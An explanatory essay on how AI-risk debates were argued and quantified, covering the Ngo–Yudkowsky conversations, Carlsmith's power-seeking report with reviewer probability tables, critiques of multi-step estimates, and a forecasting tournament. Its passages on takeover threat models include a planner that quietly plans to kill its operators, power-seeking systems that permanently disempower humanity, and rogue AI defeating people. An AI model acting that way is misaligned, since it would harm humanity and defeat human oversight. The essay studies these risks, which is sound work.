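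Ngo was not persuaded. He asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without pursuing anything. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo guessed that it would be about training, because a system whose plans are rated by people learns to write plans that get high ratings, which may not be good plans. Yudkowsky replied that even if the training works perfectly, a good plan is still a path to an outcome, so whatever produced it has already done the dangerous work. He said a planner without consequentialism would be "nonwet water".

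The wrong guess showed both of them what had failed to get across. Ngo proposed a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that if someone describes the real world to it as a hypothetical, it becomes the dangerous system without any internal change. Ngo thought they were getting closer. He asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

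By this point Ngo had in mind systems slightly above human level, while Yudkowsky thought such systems would be too weak to carry out the "pivotal act" he considered necessary, one that stops everyone else from building something deadly. The disagreement had moved from how minds work to what the first advanced systems would have to accomplish, and from there to what governments might do. In their next conversation, Ngo said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about AI cognition. When Ngo asked how likely it was that some unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity, Yudkowsky said he did not find numbers especially helpful there and would probably not publish one, but when pressed on whether it was above or below 10%, he said below.

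### Ngo's own account

Ngo had spent most of these sessions asking questions, so on 25 September he circulated a statement of his own view. AI had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding with systems much narrower than people had expected to need. He thought this would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, much office work and "many types of scientific research", a phrase MIRI quotes in its summary.

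Ngo gave two reasons. First, he thought that memorising patterns and understanding them lie on a continuum, because a system that must store more and more patterns has to start representing what they have in common. He conceded that he had come to this view only after seeing the GPT models, and that his view had been closer to Yudkowsky's before. Second, he used the comparison with chimpanzees that Yudkowsky had used in 2008. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and diverged recently, so Ngo doubted that a new kind of thinking explains the difference in what the two species achieve. He attributed the difference mostly to culture, which lets each generation build on the last. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so he thought they should not make a sudden jump when they acquire it.

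He also said that most of his probability of catastrophe came from systems trained by open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error over long periods without a bounded task. He thought these systems were a long way off because feedback from the real world is slow, and that people training systems on bounded tasks would change the situation before they arrived.

Yudkowsky commented in the margin that he did not mind the idea of AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before the world ended. He thought designing molecular machinery was a problem of a different order. He also replied that one can accept a continuum between memorising and understanding and still doubt that systems built like GPT can go all the way along it. This exchange got further than the live one in one respect, because both men had now named kinds of task that they did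 or did not expect AI to master safely, and an observer could later compare those expectations with events.

### Double crux

The participants often used the word "crux", which many of them knew from a procedure called *double crux*. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, taught the procedure at workshops. Two people first make their disagreement specific. Each then looks for claims that would change their own mind, and they compare lists. If they find a claim that matters to both and that they disagree about, they discuss that claim instead of the original dispute. They repeat this until they reach something they can look up or test.

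Suppose Ana wants her city to make buses free and Ben does not. Ana thinks free buses would get people out of their cars, while Ben thinks most of the new passengers would otherwise walk or cycle. If each would switch sides on learning that the other is right about this, they have found a double crux and can look at surveys from cities that have tried free buses. But if Ana would still want free buses because they help poor people, car traffic is not her crux, and the surveys can change only Ben's mind.

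Ngo and Yudkowsky got through most of these steps. Within twenty minutes, Ngo had named a crux: whether AI systems could speed up alignment research before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky said that much of other people's optimism rests on the idea that less dangerous uses of AI could save the world, and called this a crux of his own. Soares proposed a shared version, asking whether a system able to perform a pivotal act would by default use its outputs to steer the future. Ngo accepted it for some pivotal acts but not for all. They could not take the last step because in 2021 there was nothing to look up.

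There seem to be no controlled trials of double crux, so the evidence for it is mainly workshop experience and conversations like this one. The method works better for beliefs that rest on one argument, because the person can say what would change their mind. If someone puts the risk at 10% because of thirty weak considerations, no single claim would do that, since losing any one of them would barely move the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute later dealt with this by measuring cruxes numerically, so that partial changes of mind count too.

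### Restating the other side's view

Soares repeatedly asked for paraphrases. Ngo wrote summaries of Yudkowsky's position and Yudkowsky corrected them, sometimes by a single word. Ngo had written that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this turned a conditional forecast into a declaration of defeat, and they settled on a version that began from the current trajectory. Ngo also wrote that an AI system able to do difficult tasks "will need" a general kind of search. Yudkowsky replied that almost nothing is necessary in principle. He was talking about what developers would probably build first. A critic who missed these differences would have attacked a stronger claim than Yudkowsky was making.

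The paraphrasing went mostly one way. When asked to summarise Ngo's position, Yudkowsky doubted that he could do it without producing a straw man. In a later session, Soares suggested that each restate the other's position. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual because he found what he called "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, and they changed the subject. Unless both sides try to restate each other's views, neither can tell whether the other is rejecting the view they actually hold. Other participants did some of the paraphrasing afterwards. The last transcript in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), begins with summaries of the Ngo debate, and Shah later revised his and published it in a newsletter for alignment researchers.

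### Describing a concrete future

Another method is to ask an optimist for one detailed story in which things go well. Soares asked for this in a discussion after the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). He compared a vague hope to a number that is both odd and even. Someone can believe in such a number while thinking about one property at a time, but will see the problem when they try to write it down. Similarly, a person may expect slow AI progress, cautious companies and competent governments, and notice only when writing the story that two of these conflict.

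Shah did not see why he should pick one future. He keeps many in mind and gives each a probability, and he thought that reasoning from a single favourite would give bad results. Arithmetic supports this, since a story with ten independent details, each 80% likely to be right, has only about an 11% chance of being right as a whole. Another participant replied that the story does not have to be likely, and only has to show that the things someone expects can all happen together. Shah agreed that this was useful.

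Christiano suspected that the method would still not settle much between him and Yudkowsky. Everyone agrees that any particular story is improbable. But when a hopeful story breaks a regularity Yudkowsky believes in, he counts it as evidence of confusion, while the person who told it sees an ordinary scenario that is unlikely only because it is detailed. They then return to arguing about whether the regularity exists, though they now know which one they disagree about.

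### Listing agreements first

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied with a list of 19 points on which he agreed with Yudkowsky, followed by a longer list of disagreements. He put the agreements first partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine. In the comments he put the risk of humanity losing control in this way at more like 20% than 99.99%. Readers could not have learned this from the arguments on either list. One reader had guessed that Christiano's figure was anywhere from 30% to 90%, and was relieved.

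The format also produced claims narrow enough to examine. Christiano wrote that in virtually every field, checking research is much easier than producing it. If so, people might be able to safely use research by AI systems they do not trust. Readers asked for examples and counterexamples, and one offered Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before someone found the error. Another reader thought that many of the disagreements could be explained by a single one about how useful AI will become, including for alignment research, before it is catastrophically dangerous. Ngo had named nearly the same crux nine months earlier.

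Christiano gave little justification for many of his points, and one reviewer thought the post showed that simply stating beliefs can be useful. A researcher mentioned having written a list similar to Christiano's but keeping it private. When Yudkowsky asked why, several commenters said his condescension toward people who proposed ideas had made them reluctant to publish any. If they were right, there were more disagreements than were published.

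### Can practice replace proof?

Yudkowsky thinks his intuition did not get through because people acquire this kind of judgement only by working through problems. He cites a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about students who could recite how light becomes polarised when it reflects off "a medium with an index", but did not realise that this described sunlight on the water outside. He says that he too failed to grasp the general idea of optimisation from the examples of human intelligence and evolution, and understood it only when he worked out a third case, a time-travel story. He does not know which exercises to set for other people. When he talks someone out of one design for a perpetual motion machine, they come back with a more complicated one.

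Experts in other fields also have intuitions they struggle to explain. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say how she knows, and she would be wrong to become less confident because she explains it badly. One defender of Yudkowsky argued that an expert's confidence should depend on how often they are right, not on whether they can persuade others.

Ngo replied by asking for predictions. Yudkowsky had said that his fears rest on nothing more exotic than *expected utility*, the theory that agents weigh outcomes by how much they want them and how likely they are. Ngo said that if this theory is as deep as Yudkowsky believes, it should have predicted something surprising that people could check. He argued from the history of science that clever people have often found a theory that fits everything known so far and been badly wrong about how much the fit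 proves. Scientists, he said, have found few safeguards against this apart from predicting what they do not yet know. He cited the 2008 debate as an example, since self-improvement had looked like the idea that mattered and AI then advanced by another route.

Yudkowsky thought the demand for new predictions was misplaced. He argued that the theory does predict that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect, and that people give it no credit for this only because they already knew it. There are just two major cases of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, and both are already well known. People who refuse to use a theory until it predicts something new will still have expectations about AI, which will come from some other theory they haven't examined. The odds rule supports part of this argument, because the likelihood ratio is the same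 whether the evidence arrived before or after someone thought of the hypothesis.

However, the rule assumes that people can honestly work out what the theory would have led them to expect, which is hard to do when they already know the answer. Yudkowsky himself said that any theory can fit the past if a fallible person derives its consequences wrongly. Ngo answered that the question was whether Yudkowsky had derived them correctly.

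The comparison with nurses also has a weakness, because practice without feedback can make people more confident without making them more accurate. A nurse finds out within hours whether the patient got worse. Yudkowsky has rejected many proposals for making advanced AI safe, but nobody has built the systems in question, so he has rarely learned whether he was right. Ngo similarly said in a later discussion that it is hard to learn from working on most alignment problems, because nothing signals that one is going in the right direction.

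Ngo therefore has the stronger argument about what other people should believe. Yudkowsky may have good reasons that he cannot put into words, but people who can't inspect those reasons and have no record of results to judge him by have little reason to become as confident as he is. They could get some evidence before the final outcome. If Yudkowsky found his exercises, and people who completed them independently gave the same verdicts on new proposals, outsiders would know that he was teaching something definite, though not yet that it was true. Forecasts about nearer events would help test whether it was true. In the same series, Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to find one such forecast on which they differed, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

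### What the participants took from it

The recorded changes of mind were modest, and most were not about the central intuition. At the end of his written statement, Ngo said that stopping dangerous AI would take too much effort from governments to justify his initial optimism, which brought him closer to Yudkowsky's view. But Yudkowsky had seemed confused that anyone would care about advance predictions, and Ngo later wrote that this made him think Yudkowsky's intuitions were less solid than Yudkowsky believed.

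Yudkowsky also softened his claim that a ban on advanced AI would take international effort on the scale of a world war. Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on one Dutch maker of lithography machines, ASML. Within about ten days Yudkowsky wrote that he had "updated somewhat" and that a First World War level of cooperation might be enough, instead of a Second. He still worried that other countries would rebuild the chain, and the two soon agreed that this would probably take between two and ten years. The question was as speculative as many of the others, but Shulman's argument rested on a fact that Yudkowsky could check, and he could see why it mattered without special training.

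Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work and followed the sessions, thanked Ngo in particular for probing Yudkowsky's model closely, and said he had learned a few new things. By the third conversation, Ngo thought the format was giving diminishing returns. Yudkowsky blamed digressions into abstraction and wanted someone to take on the thankless job of stopping them. Ngo was less sure, because much of the argument depended on the abstractions.

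Some readers changed their views more than the speakers did. One, who had helped edit the transcripts, later wrote that he found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing and regretted not engaging with them more closely. He had spent about two years supporting organisations whose plans relied on these arguments being false, and he called this one of the biggest mistakes of his life. He also thought the arguments were hard for people in the field to accept, because many of them have jobs and funding that depend on the arguments being wrong.

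Seth Herd, who works on alignment, later went back through years of such discussions to find out why experienced people still disagreed. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, he describes two competing intuitions about language models. One is that they already understand human values fairly well, which is a good sign for later systems. The other is that later systems will be too different for this to help much. Herd sees some merit in both. He asked readers to point him to any debate that had got further than stating these two intuitions, because those he had read ended in minutiae and generalities.

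## Does splitting the risk into steps show where people part?

Ngo and Yudkowsky found some of their cruxes by talking, but they did not put numbers on them, so nobody could tell which crux accounted for most of their disagreement. Carlsmith's report offers a way to measure this. It gives each of its six premises a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true, so anyone can substitute their own figures and see how much each one changes the overall probability.

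### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help with those plans.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
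|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
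| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any overall planning. His doubt about the third is that developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and training against visible power-seeking might go a long way towards that. He still expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. On the fourth, he expects smaller failures to give people some warning. He also sees a long way from the fourth premise to the fifth, because the fourth's trillion dollars of damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

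He raised the total to above 10% in May 2022 but published no new figures for the premises, so it is unclear which step had changed. In the original version, using optimistic and then pessimistic figures for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### Where the reviewers part

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, asked a range of people to review his draft and give their own probabilities. On the review form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked only for "a loose sense" of how likely they found each claim. Carlsmith collected the answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and later added answers from a group of superforecasters.

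| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Lost power | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
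| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
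| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

People who expect powerful AI soon are not always the most worried. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks APS systems are more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith does, but his total is by far the lowest because he gives almost no probability to the third and fifth premises. Aschenbrenner gives the same figures as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises. His total is a tenth of Carlsmith's because he expects the systems later, is more confident that society would stop them, and is unsure that losing to them would be a catastrophe. He thinks their values would probably be only slightly wrong, and might be better than human values. The matching figures may not be independent, because reviewers answered after reading a report that contained Carlsmith's numbers. Four of them also gave 80% for incentives, as Carlsmith did.

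Lifland, a forecaster, and Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, are useful to compare because each man's total is the product of his probabilities for the six premises. Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's. The next table shows how each total changes when the probability for one premise is replaced with the other man's.

| Premise replaced | Garfinkel's 0.4% becomes | Lifland's 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
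| 1. Feasible | 0.9% | 14% |
| 2. Incentives | 0.5% | 27% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 2.0% | 6% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 0.7% | 17% |
| 5. Lost power | 1.1% | 11% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.5% | 24% |

Garfinkel and Lifland differ most on the third premise. Garfinkel thinks it may turn out to be easy in practice to select for systems that do not seek power. If Lifland persuaded him otherwise, Garfinkel's total would rise fivefold, but only to 2%. If he also adopted Lifland's figures for the first and fifth premises, he would reach about 12%. They differ by a factor of about two per premise on average, always in the same direction, which multiplies to a factor of 74 across the six premises. Resolving even their largest disagreement would therefore leave them far apart.

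A numbered premise can still make a conversation more precise. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that an AI system is unlikely to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He expects progress to pass quickly through the range between the two, so the warnings Carlsmith hopes for may never come. He also doubts people would respond to them, since COVID-19 did trillions of dollars of damage and governments still had not stopped risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but disagreed about how people would respond to a really vivid disaster, such as a rogue AI system killing 50 million people. Even so, he said he was thinking of revising his fifth premise to tie it more closely to the fourth.

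People can also give probabilities for the same premise but interpret it differently. Garfinkel and Carlsmith learned only after the review that they defined planning differently. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it runs something like simulations and acts on the results. Garfinkel also required that it could improve a decision by thinking for longer, without further training, as a chess player can. Soares knowingly replaced Carlsmith's definition of an APS system with his own broader idea of a dangerous one. Some of the difference between any two reviewers' estimates in the table may therefore come from definitions.

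### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one took part. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's forecasts on a shared platform. In May 2023, the company took the median of their latest forecasts.

Their total of 1% is a fifth of Carlsmith's original figure, but they are more worried than he was about the first half of the argument. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%. Their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%, because they are more confident that people would contain the failures. Someone who tried to change their minds by arguing that advanced AI is near, or that alignment is hard, would be arguing for things they already believed more strongly than Carlsmith did.

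The forecasters also give only 40% to the last premise, that humanity permanently losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Discoveries about how AI systems work would not settle this question. Carlsmith regards it as largely ethical and sees less reason to defer to forecasters about it.

Good Judgment also asked a few questions outside the chain. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans in all areas, by 2070, and an 80% chance of APS systems by the same date. The definitions differ, so the two answers could both be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap. If AGI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%.

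Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The written reviews had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust the superforecasters' record on questions this distant. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he is. He added that much of the disagreement may be about how much weight each consideration deserves. The chain of premises showed where they disagreed, but when they explained their figures, they were again comparing intuitions.

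### Do long chains push the total down?

Multiplying probabilities in this way is correct as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps. The objection is that people rarely manage this, and that they avoid figures close to 100%. Someone who calls a step "very likely" might write down 80% or 95%. Over six steps, 80% each gives a total of 26%, while 95% each gives 74%.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
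|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

Failing to condition on earlier steps can distort the estimate even more. Suppose half the students on a course pass all six exams and the other half fail all six. A student picked at random has a 50% chance of passing each exam. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%, but the chance of passing all six is 50%, because anyone who passes the first exam will pass the rest.

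Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online reference entry, illustrates the problem with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to get through six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The low starting figure may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people. The clearer error was to assume that, after winning four stages, Trump would still have no better than an even chance at the fifth. People find it hard to imagine how much they would learn from an unexpected success.

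Arbital also warns that a stage may be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, and that a motivated skeptic can keep adding stages. Yudkowsky calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

Soares thinks the 5% estimate comes mostly from this effect. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which multiplies out to 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's figure falls in between. Soares's own quick figures gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six, although his opinion had not changed.

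Carlsmith concedes that the total probability may depend too much on the number of premises. He replies that a short argument can also mislead, because it may hide how many separate things have to happen, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. In his exchange with Soares, he gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them. That prediction has several unlikely parts, and it would be wrong to judge it as a single event. Arguments differ in how many separate parts they have, and he thinks the skill is to divide them where the real uncertainties are. If one underlying fact would make several premises true together, it should be a premise itself.

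He also tested a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This match is weak support, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent between versions and admits he had become used to thinking in six steps.

In the reviews, Kokotajlo, Garfinkel and the superforecasters all directly judged the conclusion more likely than their own figures for the separate steps imply. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his stated total is 65%, partly because he distrusts long chains. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him, and he said he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, compared with the 1% they gave for the whole argument, although a product of medians need not equal the median of the individual products. This does not show that the direct judgements are better, since they are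 open to Carlsmith's objection to short arguments.

Even if the direct judgements are right, the correction is too small to explain the disagreement. Raising Garfinkel's estimate from 0.4% to 2% would still leave it at a fifteenth of Lifland's.

### Chains that end in survival

Carlsmith's chain lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, thinks it makes more sense to list what has to go right for humanity to survive. He sorts the requirements into three groups. The state of the world has to allow someone to deploy AI safely, which probably means that one organisation has a lead of several years or that all the leading ones are very cautious. Researchers have to solve the technical problem and notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation that gets there first has to tell a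 real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and avoid leaking its technology. Soares expects some of this to fail, and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

The objection to multiplying the steps that lead to catastrophe also applies to multiplying the steps that lead to survival, except that this makes catastrophe look more likely. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares gives an example in which survival requires three things by 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is good at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and an apparent 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares does not endorse these numbers, but they show that the same cautious way of assigning probabilities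 can put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or 77.5%, depending on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or survival.

A person could accept both sets of figures, a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival, without noticing that they leave 72.5% unaccounted for. This gap exists because neither list covers every route to its outcome. Carlsmith says his total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, though he would add only a percentage point or two for this. He says Soares's example also leaves out some routes, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If both products are lower bounds, the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 77.5%, a range that covers most of the estimates in the AI debate. Anyone who writes only one of the lists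 and treats the product as their answer assigns the unexplained 72.5% to the other outcome without arguing for it.

Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways for things to turn out fine, and reached 95% for avoiding catastrophe. But this is the same calculation in reverse. Any one item on the list is enough for survival, so six items at 50% each would give a survival chance of 98.4%. Soares suggests a harder exercise, in which people write one chain of things that must all happen for catastrophe and another of things that must all happen for survival, and then reconcile the two.

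In his 2022 post, Soares admits that the requirements on his list are correlated. If humanity handles one problem well, it will probably handle others well too, so a longer list cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He says human competence is the one variable that could overturn his conclusion, and he thinks the response to COVID-19 is a bad sign. This is more informative than his list because it identifies a belief that would change many of the steps at once. Differing beliefs about competence would also help explain a pattern like the one between Lifland and Garfinkel, where one person gives every premise a higher probability.

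Each framing also makes some assumptions easy to overlook. A commenter on Soares's post, titotal, objected that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. This is close to Carlsmith's fifth premise, to which the superforecasters give 5% and Thorstad 0.5%, so a reader who used only Soares's list might miss one of the largest disagreements in the debate. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's chain encourages people to ask whether a particular system will take over, when the harder task is to reach a state in which none of the many developers ever deploys one that could. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other questions, including whether people would misuse AI that works as intended.

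### The "Doom Train" at Manifest 2026

A popular version of the method skips the multiplication. At Manifest 2026, an event that draws forecasters and AI researchers, a producer from Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates* took an audience through the "Doom Train". It has eleven main stops, each an objection at which a passenger can get off before reaching a high p(doom). The first is that AGI is not coming soon. Later ones include the claims that AI will not be a physical threat, that superalignment (aligning AI far more capable than humans) is a tractable problem, and that an unaligned system would spare us. Most stops include more specific objections, such as that people could simply switch off the power.

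Asking people which step they reject quickly separates those who doubt that AI will become powerful from those who expect powerful AI to be friendly, and the two groups need different conversations. It reveals little about how far apart their estimates are. Someone who gives each of the eleven steps a 70% chance of going the pessimists' way has no obvious reason to reject any of them, since each seems more likely than not. But if each figure assumes that the earlier steps went the pessimists' way, the chance that all eleven do is about 2%.

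Knowing where someone gets off also doesn't show what they think about later stops. Someone with Thorstad's figures might get off over alignment, but if they were then convinced that the third premise was certain, their total would rise only to about 0.02%, because they would still doubt that AI could permanently disempower humanity. The eleventh stop, "AI doomerism is bad epistemology", is not a step towards catastrophe, and someone who gets off there may reject the idea of putting a probability on doom. Probabilities for the other ten stops would then not describe their view.

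## What happened when experts and forecasters argued for months?

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report could argue only with one another. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with people who considered AI far more dangerous, and asked each group to explain its views to the other.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for his work on superforecasters, led the research team. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, told applicants they would work in teams on explanations that "persuade others to change their views".

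The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and then revised them in teams. Superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments only in the later stages. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, the organisers awarded prizes for good explanations because they wanted to reward people for improving others' forecasts as well as their own.

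Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring* for forecasts about years after 2030. Each forecaster gave an estimate and also guessed what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and the best guessers got the highest scores. If the experts' median was 5%, someone who had guessed 6% scored better than someone who had guessed 20%, regardless of their own estimates. This gave forecasters a reason to listen to the other side, but not to agree with it.

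The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades, so it is unclear whether any recorded event would count as a catastrophe by this definition. The table gives the median forecasts for AI, as Hadshar reports them.

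| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to about 37 for extinction by 2050 and about eight for 2100, although the gap in percentage points grows.

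In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction if AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. This assumption raised the median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about what happens once AGI exists. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts.

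Both groups also thought AI deserved more attention. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, each group gave AI the largest share. The one exception was in the final survey, where superforecasters put nuclear war first when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the risks. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

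### Explanations for the stalemate

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Alexander had expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce agreement.

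Several readers and participants blamed the tournament, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes their main complaints. Damien Laird wrote that team members posted fewer comments and messages over the months. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was too little even for a smart person. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on an online forum where people worry about AI that he had mostly forgotten smart people could think AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

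The complaint about expertise is hard to assess. The organisers say the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading industry and academic labs, but a participant who never met one on their team would have learned nothing from them.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation: people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't soon be proved wrong. They think the deadlock would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

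The first of these findings could also arise without any fear of embarrassment, because someone who expects the danger to start when AI surpasses humans will make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimate is harder to explain innocently, since the forecasters were competing to predict each other's answers and had spent months reading what the others wrote. But both findings are about the people who were most worried, so they don't directly explain why the superforecasters didn't change their estimates.

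The scores also don't show which side should have moved. People who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, below the median for all superforecasters. Superforecasters as a group also scored higher than experts, but Hadshar notes that they were better only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts, so they may just know one another well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that have since resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that both groups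 underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters.

### A smaller group and more time

The institute designed its follow-up partly to test complaints about the tournament. If people had failed to agree because they had too little time, the wrong opponents or a poor grasp of each other's arguments, fixing those problems should bring their views closer together.

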